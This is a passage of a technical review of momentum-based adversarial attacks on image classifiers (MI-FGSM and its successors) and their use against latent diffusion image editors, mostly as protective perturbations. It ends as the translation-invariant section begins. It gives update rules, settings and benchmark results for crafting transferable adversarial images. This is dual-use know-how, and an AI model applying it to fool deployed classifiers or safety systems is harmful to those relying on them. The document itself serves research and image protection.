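# Momentum-based and translation-invariant attacks on image classifiers, and how well they transfer to generative image models

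## Background: adversarial images, transfer between models, and attacks on image generators

Momentum attacks and translation-invariant attacks are two methods of making adversarial images, which are images changed slightly to make a machine-learning model handle them wrongly. Researchers published the first method in 2017 and the second in 2019, both against image classifiers. Each modifies an older method that changes an image in small steps along the gradient of a model's loss. A momentum attack steps along an accumulated sum of past gradients, and a translation-invariant attack smooths each gradient with a kernel. Both changes are meant to help an image crafted on one classifier fool others.

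Since 2023, researchers have also applied the older attack method to image generators, mostly to stop strangers from editing photographs or imitating paintings. Momentum and translation invariance may not improve these attacks, because a generator doesn't predict a label and its gradients come from a different kind of computation.

### Adversarial images and their budget

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake while still resembling a valid input to a human. Nobody can write "resembling, to a human" into an optimisation problem, so researchers substitute a numerical limit. Let $x$ be the original image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the array of changes that the attacker adds to it. The usual limit is

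$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 16 on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files, about 6% of the full range. Some papers bound the $L_2$ norm instead (the square root of the summed squared changes), which allows a large change in a few pixels if the rest stay nearly fixed.

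An attacker's options within the budget depend on access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients exactly. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but can craft an image on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then use it on the target model. How well this works is called transferability. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which introduced the momentum attack, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) stressed that such an attack needs no queries to the target. They contrasted it with training a surrogate on the target's own outputs, which takes an enormous number of queries on a large dataset.

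### One step or many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why changing an image by a few grey levels can affect the output of a network that recognises objects well. Suppose the model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs even though each input still moves by only $\epsilon$. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 input values, so tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, and that this also explains transfer between models.

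The argument leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how the loss responds to each colour value. The method uses only the sign of each entry, so every colour value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one gradient computation. With a budget of 0.007 on Goodfellow and colleagues' scale, it changed how the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda.

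The obvious extension is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, wrote this plain iterative attack (I-FGSM) as

$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x^{adv}_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_i, y)\big) \Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping operation returns any value that has strayed outside the budget to its edge. They moved each value by 1 per step, which at a budget of 16 came to 20 steps. Dong and colleagues instead divide the budget by the number of steps, so that the image cannot leave the permitted range.

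Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure as I-FGSM. According to *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020), the difference is that PGD starts from a random point near $x$ and I-FGSM starts from $x$ itself. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around an example to see where the loss would level off. Papers on generators sometimes use the name PGD for runs that start from the unaltered image, so the two names mean nearly the same thing in that literature.

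Taking more steps makes an attack stronger on the surrogate but usually weaker on other models. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with four independently trained Inception networks, a family of classifiers, at a budget of 16. They counted how many of the adversarial images that fooled the surrogate also fooled the target. Between two Inception v3 networks with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, 56% of the one-step images transferred, compared with 46% of the plain iterative ones. A more aggressive iterative method, which steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time but transferred in only 13% of cases.

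The filter accounts for much of the gap. The one-step attack fails more often on its own surrogate, and the filter leaves those failures out of its score. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all the images, the target misclassified 52% of the one-step images and 51% of the plain iterative ones. The aggressive method transfers worse than the other two with or without the filter. The target misclassified 32% of all its images, and a standard network of this kind already misclassifies about 22% of unaltered photographs.

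Dong and colleagues found the same pattern a year later. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FGSM fooled it on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. FGSM transferred better in 22 of their 24 pairings of a surrogate with a different target, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) confirmed that I-FGSM with four or more steps transfers less well than FGSM.

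By 2017, attacks faced a trade-off between strength on the surrogate and transfer to other models. Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that iterative attacks overfit the parameters of one network. Dong and colleagues accepted this explanation and added that FGSM has the reverse problem because it assumes that the loss is linear over the whole budget, which is false for large budgets. They designed the momentum attack to keep the strength of iterative attacks without losing transfer.

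### Latent diffusion models

Most of the generators that researchers have attacked in this way are latent diffusion models, the best known of which is Stable Diffusion. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this three-part design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image into a smaller array called the latent, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into an image in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together first, and many different generators can then use the same pair. Attacks can transfer between these generators because a perturbation that corrupts the shared encoder's output corrupts the input to every model built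 on it.

Between encoder and decoder sits the denoiser, a neural network that learns to remove noise from latents. During training, the procedure mixes a clean latent with random noise $n$ at a randomly chosen noise level $t$,

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards 0 as $t$ rises, so that a high level leaves almost nothing of the image. The denoiser $\hat n_\theta$ receives $z_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction:

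$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,n,\,t}\; \big\lVert n - \hat n_\theta(z_t, t) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser many times, guided each time by a text prompt. To edit an existing picture, it starts from a noised version of that picture's latent. A variant called inpainting also uses a mask to keep part of the image unchanged. Both kinds of editing pass the user's image through the encoder, and an attacker can exploit this step.

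The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a convolutional network. Recent editors such as Flux Kontext replace it with a transformer but keep the latent encoder, as Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Copying As Defense*. An attack on the encoder therefore still has a target in these editors, whereas an attack designed for the U-Net has to work on a transformer instead.

### Three losses for attacking a generator

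The iterative method needs only a quantity to raise or lower and its gradient with respect to the image. For a classifier, that quantity is $J$, but a latent diffusion model has several candidates, which Chen, Dong and Xie (2024) sort into three types in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*.

An encoder attack uses the encoder alone. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed it as part of a method known as PhotoGuard. They solve

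$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{targ} \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $z_{targ}$ is the latent of some unrelated picture, for instance a plain grey one. If the attack succeeds, the photograph looks unchanged to a person, while its latent is close to that of a grey rectangle. Salman and colleagues used a budget of 16 and 200 steps. The gradient passes through one network once, which makes this the cheapest of the three.

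A Monte Carlo attack turns the training objective round. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted an image to which the model assigns as low a probability as possible. No one can compute that probability directly for a diffusion model, so their algorithm, AdvDM, raises the training loss instead:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{n,\,t}\; \big\lVert n - \hat n_\theta(z'_t, t) \big\rVert_2^2 , \qquad z'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; n .$$

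The expectation runs over every noise level and every possible noise array. At each step, AdvDM estimates it from one randomly drawn level and array, computes the gradient for that draw, and moves the image by the sign of that gradient. Because the draws differ, successive gradients differ even when the image has barely changed. In the plain iterative attack on a classifier, the same image always gives the same gradient.

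A chain attack differentiates through the whole editing process. Let $f(x, c)$ be the edited picture that the model returns for image $x$ under conditions $c$ (the prompt and any mask). Salman and colleagues, who called this the diffusion attack, solve

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\lVert f(x+\delta, c) - x_{targ} \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

so that the final output approaches a chosen target image. Since $f$ contains the denoiser many times over, the full computation did not fit on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory, and they differentiated through only a few denoising steps. The extra expense bought a different effect. In one of their examples the prompt asks for two men in a wedding. After an encoder attack the model still produced men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. After a chain attack the suits were gone.

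Some attacks fall outside these categories. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) attacks the output of individual layers inside the model, and Abdel Magid and colleagues manipulate the attention pattern of a transformer-based editor. But all of these attacks can use the same iterative loop, and momentum or gradient smoothing can be added to that loop without changing the loss.

### What counts as success

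An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label. Success is harder to judge from an edited image, because the same photograph yields a different edit under every prompt and random seed, and a strange result may have nothing to do with the attack. Salman and colleagues controlled for the seed by finding one that gave a realistic edit of the clean image, then reusing it for the attacked image.

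Most attacks on generators are meant as protective perturbations. The attacker is technically a photographer or painter who alters their own picture before posting it, and the adversary is whoever later tries to edit or imitate it. Salman and colleagues were concerned with manipulated photographs of people, and Liang and colleagues with the copying of an artist's style. Abdel Magid and colleagues observe that protection can therefore have different objectives. A garbled output would satisfy both kinds of owner. An output that follows the prompt perfectly but no longer shows the original person might satisfy someone who fears impersonation, but it would be useless to someone who wants the edit to fail.

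Researchers mostly rely on four automatic measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Direction that means a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Neural-network features of two sets of images, such as edits of attacked images and edits of clean ones | Higher |
| CLIP score | An edited image and its text prompt, using CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space | Lower |
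| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | The edit of an attacked image and the edit of its clean original, pixel by pixel | Lower |
| LPIPS | Two images, by neural-network features that track human judgements of similarity | Higher, between the two edits |

LPIPS and PSNR also measure how visible the perturbation is when they are computed between the attacked image and its clean original, before any editing. The desired direction is then reversed, and the owner wants a low LPIPS or a high PSNR. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026), a study of how image protections hold up under repeated editing, lists LPIPS among measures of this kind.

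None of the four metrics means much without a control, because an attack's score alone doesn't show whether it did more damage than random noise. In a test of 60 edits on Stable Diffusion v1.5, Salman and colleagues obtained an FID of 130.6 for the encoder attack and 167.6 for the chain attack. Random noise of the same strength gave 82.57, even though it had almost no visible effect on the edits. The PSNR values gave the same ranking, with 14.91 for the encoder attack, 13.58 for the chain attack and 19.21 for noise. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, by contrast, the encoder attack on the same model barely differed from random noise. Noise did slightly more damage by FID (179.0 against 172.5), and the PSNR values were nearly equal (15.49 for noise and 15.58 for the attack). The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the later experiment took 15 steps instead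 of 200 and pushed the encoding away from its original value without aiming at a grey image.

Edits change even unprotected images, so a further control is needed. Tang and Bharati applied the same edits to protected and unprotected images. A single edit by InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, lowered the average similarity of unprotected images to their originals from 1.000 to 0.729. For images protected with AdvDM, the average similarity after the edit was 0.270. Only the difference between the two averages is due to the perturbation.

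The CLIP score is the hardest of the four to interpret, because an attack may push it in either direction. Salman and colleagues reported that their chain attack lowered the match between edit and prompt. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, edited several thousand photographs with and without PhotoGuard's perturbation and found that edits of the protected versions often matched the prompt better. On photographs with everyday captions, the score rose or stayed level for 54% of images when the prompt was close to the original caption, and for 62% when it was far from it. When the prompt asked for a change of artistic style, the share was 78%. They suggest that the perturbation acts as additional noise, which the denoiser replaces with new content guided by the text. This fits the earlier example of the wedding suits,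 where the attack damaged the encoding but the prompt still guided the edit. A falling CLIP score is therefore decent evidence that an attack has disrupted prompt-following, but a steady or rising score does not show that the attack had no effect.

Some recent work avoids the problem by counting how many edits succeed. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that editors made the requested change to 81.4% of unprotected images and 24.0% of images protected with the researchers' own method. This measure is closer to what an image's owner cares about and to a classifier's error rate. Most older experiments provide only the four measures in the table.

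### Four meanings of "transfer to generators"

Protective perturbations need to transfer between models because the owner of a picture cannot choose which software a stranger will use on it, or foresee which models will exist in five years. Salman and colleagues conceded that their perturbations might fail against future models and that no perturbation transfers perfectly. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that protections made on one surrogate often degrade under a different editing pipeline. Techniques that improved transfer between classifiers are an obvious thing to try, but "transfer to generators" can mean four different things.

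1. Does an image crafted on a classifier disturb a generator? Someone might run the momentum attack on Inception v3 and give the result to Stable Diffusion. The two models need have nothing in common except the image.
2. Does the recipe help when the loss comes from a generator? Here the attacker keeps momentum or gradient smoothing and replaces the classifier's loss with an encoder, Monte Carlo or chain loss.
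3. Does an image crafted on one generator work on another, for instance from one version of Stable Diffusion to the next, or to an editor with a different architecture?
4. Can a generator help to craft images that fool classifiers? In this case the generator is a tool and the target is still a classifier. Liang and colleagues remarked in 2023 that earlier research on adversarial examples and generative models had mainly been of this kind.

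The available evidence mainly concerns using the recipe with a generator's loss (question 2) and transferring images between generators (question 3). These questions partly overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that the surrogate and the target differ even when only one generator is involved, because the owner does not know what prompt, mask or settings a stranger will choose. An image crafted with the Monte Carlo loss must also transfer from a single denoising step to an editing process that the attacker never ran. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* therefore separates transfer between prompts from transfer between models.

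Even so, answering one of these two questions does not answer the other. A modification may raise a generator's loss faster, and so do more damage to that generator's edits, without producing images that work better against other models. Similarly, the plain iterative attack on classifiers was more effective than the one-step attack against the surrogate but, in most pairings, less effective against other models.

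## The momentum attack: algorithm and first experiments

To improve the transfer of I-FGSM, Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Intel Labs China added momentum, a technique from numerical optimisation that dates from 1964. They called the resulting attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. An optimiser with momentum moves along a running total of past gradients, so one odd gradient can't easily reverse its direction, and the optimiser tends to get past small humps and poor local maxima.

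### The update rule

The attacker picks a budget $\epsilon$, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$. The step size is $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ (1.6 for a budget of 16 and ten steps), the image starts as the unaltered original, and the accumulated gradient starts at $g_0 = 0$. Each step then has two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

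The fraction in the first line is the current gradient divided by its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale of the gradient varies between iterations. Without the division, a single large gradient could outweigh everything the attack had accumulated before it. Dividing every entry by the same number preserves the proportions between pixels, and Dong and colleagues note that any other norm would also work. The division matters only when the attack adds several gradients together. In the plain iterative attack it would change nothing, because the sign step discards the scale.

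The decay factor sets how much the past counts. Writing $u_s$ for the normalised gradient at step $s$ and unrolling the first line gives

$$g_{t+1} = u_t + \mu\, u_{t-1} + \mu^2 u_{t-2} + \dots + \mu^t u_0 .$$

If the decay factor $\mu$ is 0, the attack uses only the current gradient and is the same as I-FGSM. If $\mu = 1$, the attack sums all gradients so far with equal weight. Above 1, older gradients have more weight than recent ones, and at $\mu = 2$ the first gradient has more weight than all the later ones together. A very large $\mu$ would therefore make every step follow the signs of the first gradient, as FGSM does in a single step.

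The second line is the familiar sign step, applied to the accumulated total.

A two-pixel image shows how the momentum attack differs from the plain attack. Suppose the step is 1.6, $\mu = 1$, and the first two normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.8).

| Step | Normalised gradient | Plain attack: perturbation afterwards | Accumulated gradient | Momentum attack: perturbation afterwards |
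|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (0, +3.2) | (0.4, 1.2) | (+3.2, +3.2) |

Both attacks take the same first step, so they compute the same gradient at the second. The plain attack follows the signs of that gradient and returns pixel 1 to its starting value. The momentum attack adds −0.2 to the stored 0.6, gets 0.4, and moves pixel 1 up again, to +3.2. Any $\mu$ above one third would also move pixel 1 up, since $0.6\mu - 0.2$ is then positive.

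The example also shows what the normalisation does. Suppose the first raw gradient had been ten times smaller, (0.06, 0.04), and the attack had added the raw gradients without normalising them. The total for pixel 1 would have been 0.06 − 0.2 = −0.14, so the attack would have reversed the direction in which it was changing the pixel.

Two variants need only small changes to the algorithm. In a targeted attack, which aims for a specific wrong label, $J$ is the loss for that label and the image moves against the accumulated gradient instead of along it. With an $L_2$ budget, $\alpha\, g_{t+1}/\lVert g_{t+1}\rVert_2$ replaces the sign step, so each colour value moves in proportion to its accumulated gradient.

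### The ImageNet experiment

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images in 1,000 categories. They chose photographs that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly, so that ordinary errors would not be counted as successful attacks. Four of the classifiers (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) were trained normally, and each served in turn as the surrogate. The other three were defended by ensemble adversarial training, in which the training data include adversarial images crafted on other networks. The budget was 16, the iterative attacks took ten steps, and $\mu$ was 1.

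With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the attacks fooled the following percentages of images.

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Defended Inception-ResNet v2 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Adding momentum to the plain iterative attack did not reduce its success on the surrogate and roughly doubled its transfer to other models. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks in all 24 pairings of a surrogate with a different target, so the result did not depend on the choice of surrogate. The pattern was the same under an $L_2$ budget, where success on Inception v4 rose from 39.9% to 67.6% for images crafted on Inception v3.

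The attack is weakest in the last row. Its 7.8% success rate is again nearly double 4.1%, but more than nine images in ten still failed to fool the model. Even the best pairing with a defended target reached only 26.1%, and Dong and colleagues called the attack ineffective against such models when it uses one surrogate.

Other groups have rerun the comparison between Inception v3 and Inception v4 with their own sets of 1,000 images. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, measured success rates of 27.5% for I-FGSM and 54.3% for MI-FGSM. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, measured 20.3% and 44.5%. The rates differ by up to ten points between papers, which is a reason not to compare them across papers. The gain from momentum varies much less, from 24 to 27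 points across all three papers.

### Decay factor, number of steps and budget

Dong and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. As they raised $\mu$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the success rate against each of the other normally trained models rose to a peak at around $\mu = 1$ and then fell. This would be expected if the two extremes resemble I-FGSM and FGSM, which both transfer worse.

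In the second test they varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. With a single step, MI-FGSM and I-FGSM both reduce to FGSM. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM gradually transferred less well, while MI-FGSM kept a high success rate. They took this as support for their view that iterative attacks overfit the surrogate. Momentum also made successive updates point in more similar directions, which they suggested helps move an image out of regions where only the surrogate misclassifies it.

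Ten steps is a short test of these attacks. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, ran both for up to 20 steps on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on Inception v3. The plain attack's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with 20, and the momentum attack also got worse as the number of steps grew. They attribute the decline to the sign step, which moves every colour value by the same distance even where the gradient is tiny, so the image can keep overshooting a maximum instead of settling on it. They replace the sign with a separate scaling factor for each colour value, which can only shrink during the attack. The finding also matters for generators, because attacks on them often take far more than ten steps. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, for example, takes 200.

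In the third test, Dong and colleagues raised the budget from 1 to 40 and kept the step size at 1, so larger budgets also meant more steps. Success against ResNet-152 grew about linearly with the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller budget than the other two attacks.

At an equal budget, momentum seems to make attacks more visible. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, used FID to measure how noticeable the perturbations were, with a lower score meaning a less noticeable change. With a budget of 8 and ResNet-34 as the surrogate, I-FGSM images scored 11.7 and MI-FGSM images 30.3. This may be because momentum keeps pushing pixels towards the limit, as it did in the two-pixel example, where the plain attack undid half of its first step.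 A comparison that fixes only $\epsilon$ hides this difference in visibility, which would matter to someone adding a protective perturbation to a photograph.

### Fusing several surrogates

An image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. Dong and colleagues therefore combined momentum with a way of attacking $K$ surrogates together. A classifier first produces a number for every label, the logit, and a function named softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities. The attack averages the logits,

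$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1,$$

and computes the loss $J$ from the averaged logits as though they came from one large network. The rest of the algorithm stays as it was, although each step now needs a gradient through every surrogate.

An attacker could also average the models' probabilities or losses instead of fusing their logits. Dong and colleagues argued for logits because they preserve the logarithmic relations between the predicted probabilities. To compare the three options, they held out each of the four normally trained classifiers in turn as the target and attacked the other three. Fusing logits transferred best for every target and every attack, but by a modest margin. Against a held-out Inception v3, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images with fused logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

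Having three surrogates instead of one mattered much more than how the attack fused them. These are the success rates against Inception v3:

| Surrogates | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Best single surrogate (Inception-ResNet v2) | 37.8 | 69.8 |
| Three surrogates, fused logits | 72.1 | 87.9 |

On this target, adding surrogates helped the plain attack about as much as adding momentum did, and doing both worked better than either alone. Momentum added 16 points with three surrogates, half of what it added with one, so the two techniques evidently fix some of the same problems.

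Attacking an ensemble also worked better against the defended models. Dong and colleagues held out one defended model and attacked the other six classifiers for 20 steps. Against the defended Inception-ResNet v2, the success rate rose from 9.9% for the plain attack to 23.3% with momentum. Against one of the two defended Inception v3 networks, it rose from 18.7% to 40.3%. They concluded that ensemble adversarial training does not protect a model from black-box attacks. However, the test favored the attacker, because two of the six surrogates had gone through the same type of training as the target.

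Targeted attacks remained hard even with six surrogates and a perturbation budget of 48, three times the usual. Momentum raised the success rate against normally trained targets from 3.3–9.0% to 11.4–17.6%, but the rate against the defended models stayed below 1%.

### The 2017 competition

MI-FGSM became known largely through a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Entrants submitted programs to one of three tracks: non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 images that no entrant had seen, then ran every defence on the results. They drew the budget for each batch of 100 images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and allowed 500 seconds per batch. A non-targeted attack's score was the share of image-defence pairs in which the defence mislabelled the image. Attackers could not query the defences, so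 the contest tested how well attacks transferred.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted entries in the final round. Dong and colleagues, competing as team TSAIL, won both tracks. Their non-targeted entry was MI-FGSM with ten steps, $\mu = 1$ and the fused logits of eight surrogates, four normally trained and four adversarially trained. It scored 0.782, compared with 0.346 for the organisers' strongest baseline, one-step FGSM.

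The win is weaker evidence for momentum than it seems. The runner-up scored 0.777, only half a percentage point lower. It was also more dependable, fooling its most resistant opponent on 34.1% of images, while TSAIL's attack fooled its own most resistant opponent on only 13.6%. The winning entry also combined momentum with eight surrogates, so its score cannot show how much each contributed. The held-out tests in the original paper are better suited to measuring that.

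The targeted win, by 0.402 to 0.369, has even less to do with transfer. The team observed no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it crafted the images on several commonly used models. One of these, the defended Inception-ResNet v2, was also the organisers' strongest baseline defence. The attack was close to white-box against any rival defence built on one of these public networks. This entry also used a different update, which divided each gradient by its standard deviation, accumulated the results, rounded them to whole numbers and limited those to between −2 and 2. Each update therefore left a colour value unchanged or moved it by one or two levels.

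### Later changes to the momentum term

Many attacks since 2017 have kept the two-line structure and changed one part of it, usually where they compute the gradient they add to the total.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed a refinement of momentum that looks ahead. Since the accumulated gradient will carry the image onward anyway, their NI-FGSM first jumps to

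$$x^{nes}_t = x^{adv}_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t$$

and computes the gradient there. The jump is only for looking, and the actual step still starts from $x^{adv}_t$. If the loss is about to turn down along the current path, the gradient at the look-ahead point shows it one step early. With the same number of steps, for every number they tried between 4 and 16, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to two other models.

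The size of the jump depends on how the attack normalizes the gradient. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so if the norm is the plain sum of absolute values, the entries of $g$ average about four millionths in absolute value after the first step, and the jump would hardly change the image. The change is appreciable only if the attack divides by the mean absolute value instead. MI-FGSM gives the same result either way, because taking the sign removes any common positive factor.

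Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, objected that both methods see only points on the attack's own path. Their VMI-FGSM also samples the surroundings. At each step it computes the gradient at $N = 20$ random points $x^{adv}_t + r_i$ and stores how far their average departs from the gradient in the middle,

$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y) .$$

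At the next step, the attack adds this correction to the new gradient before normalising and accumulating it. The neighbourhood is wide, since with a budget of 16 each colour value of a sampled point may lie up to 24 away. The success rate of attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 43.6% with MI-FGSM to 71.7% with the correction. Against the defended Inception-ResNet v2, it rose from 6.2% to 17.5%, a larger gain than momentum had brought on that target.

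EMI-FGSM, the enhanced momentum attack of Wang, Lin and colleagues, samples 11 evenly spaced points along a line through the current image, instead of sampling at random. The line follows the previous step's average gradient, and the attack accumulates the mean of the gradients at these points. In their rerun of the transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the success rates were 44.5% for MI-FGSM, 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 72.7% for EMI-FGSM. An intermediate version, which looks ahead along the previous gradient alone and computes one gradient per step, reached 60.2%. Looking ahead along the previous gradient therefore worked better than looking ahead along the accumulated total, as NI-FGSM does, and averaging over several points added a further gain.

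In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks in a single benchmark. They ran each attack for ten steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The averages below cover 13 targets, including the surrogate, four vision transformers and five defences. The number of gradients per step follows the original papers.

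| Attack | Gradients per step | Where it computes them | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | At the current image, without accumulation | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | At the current image | 38.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | At the look-ahead point | 40.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | At the current image and 20 random neighbours | 52.7 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | At 11 points along the previous gradient | 54.7 |

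The look-ahead adds less than two points to MI-FGSM here. The two attacks that average gradients over many nearby images add 14 and 16 points, but they need 21 and 11 times as many gradient computations, respectively. Using the same number of computations for extra MI-FGSM steps would probably not close the gap, because its transfer deteriorates in long runs. Much of the successors' gains therefore seems to come from averaging, and less from better use of past steps. Averaging also has an obvious use with diffusion losses, whose gradients are random.

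The adaptive matrix of Tao, Long and colleagues leaves the gradient alone and alters the sign step. Their attack, AdaMI, keeps a running average of the squared accumulated gradient for each colour value $i$ and divides by its square root:

$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta\, v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,(g_{t+1,i})^2, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = P\!\left(x^{adv}_t + \alpha_t\, \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}}\right),$$

where $P$ returns the image to the permitted range, the division works entry by entry, and a tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. With $\beta = 0$ the denominator is just the absolute value of $g_{t+1}$, the quotient is its sign, and the attack becomes MI-FGSM. With a larger $\beta$, a colour value whose total has shrunk compared with earlier steps moves less than before, a distinction that the sign function cannot make. Yin and colleagues had earlier dropped the sign for a related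 reason. Their attack adapts Adam, an optimiser that also divides by a running average of this kind, and taking the sign afterwards would cancel the division.

Tao and colleagues proved that AdaMI, with steps that shrink over time, converges to the maximum when the loss is concave over the permitted range. No one has proved this for MI-FGSM. A neural network's loss need not be concave, though they argue that it may be nearly concave within a small perturbation budget. Transfer success from ResNet-34 to Inception v3 rose only from 36.8% to 38.4%, and the perturbation became slightly more noticeable as measured by FID.

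None of these successors has replaced MI-FGSM as the usual starting point. The 2026 benchmark uses it as the default loop for attacks that change something else, such as the input or the loss. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites MI-FGSM as its example of the iterative method that existing attacks usually adopt.

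## The translation-invariant attack: algorithm and first experiments

Momentum roughly doubled the transfer rate of the plain iterative attack, but an image crafted on one ordinary classifier still seldom fooled a defended one. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method meant to fool defended classifiers more often. It keeps the momentum attack's loop and changes only the gradient that goes into it.

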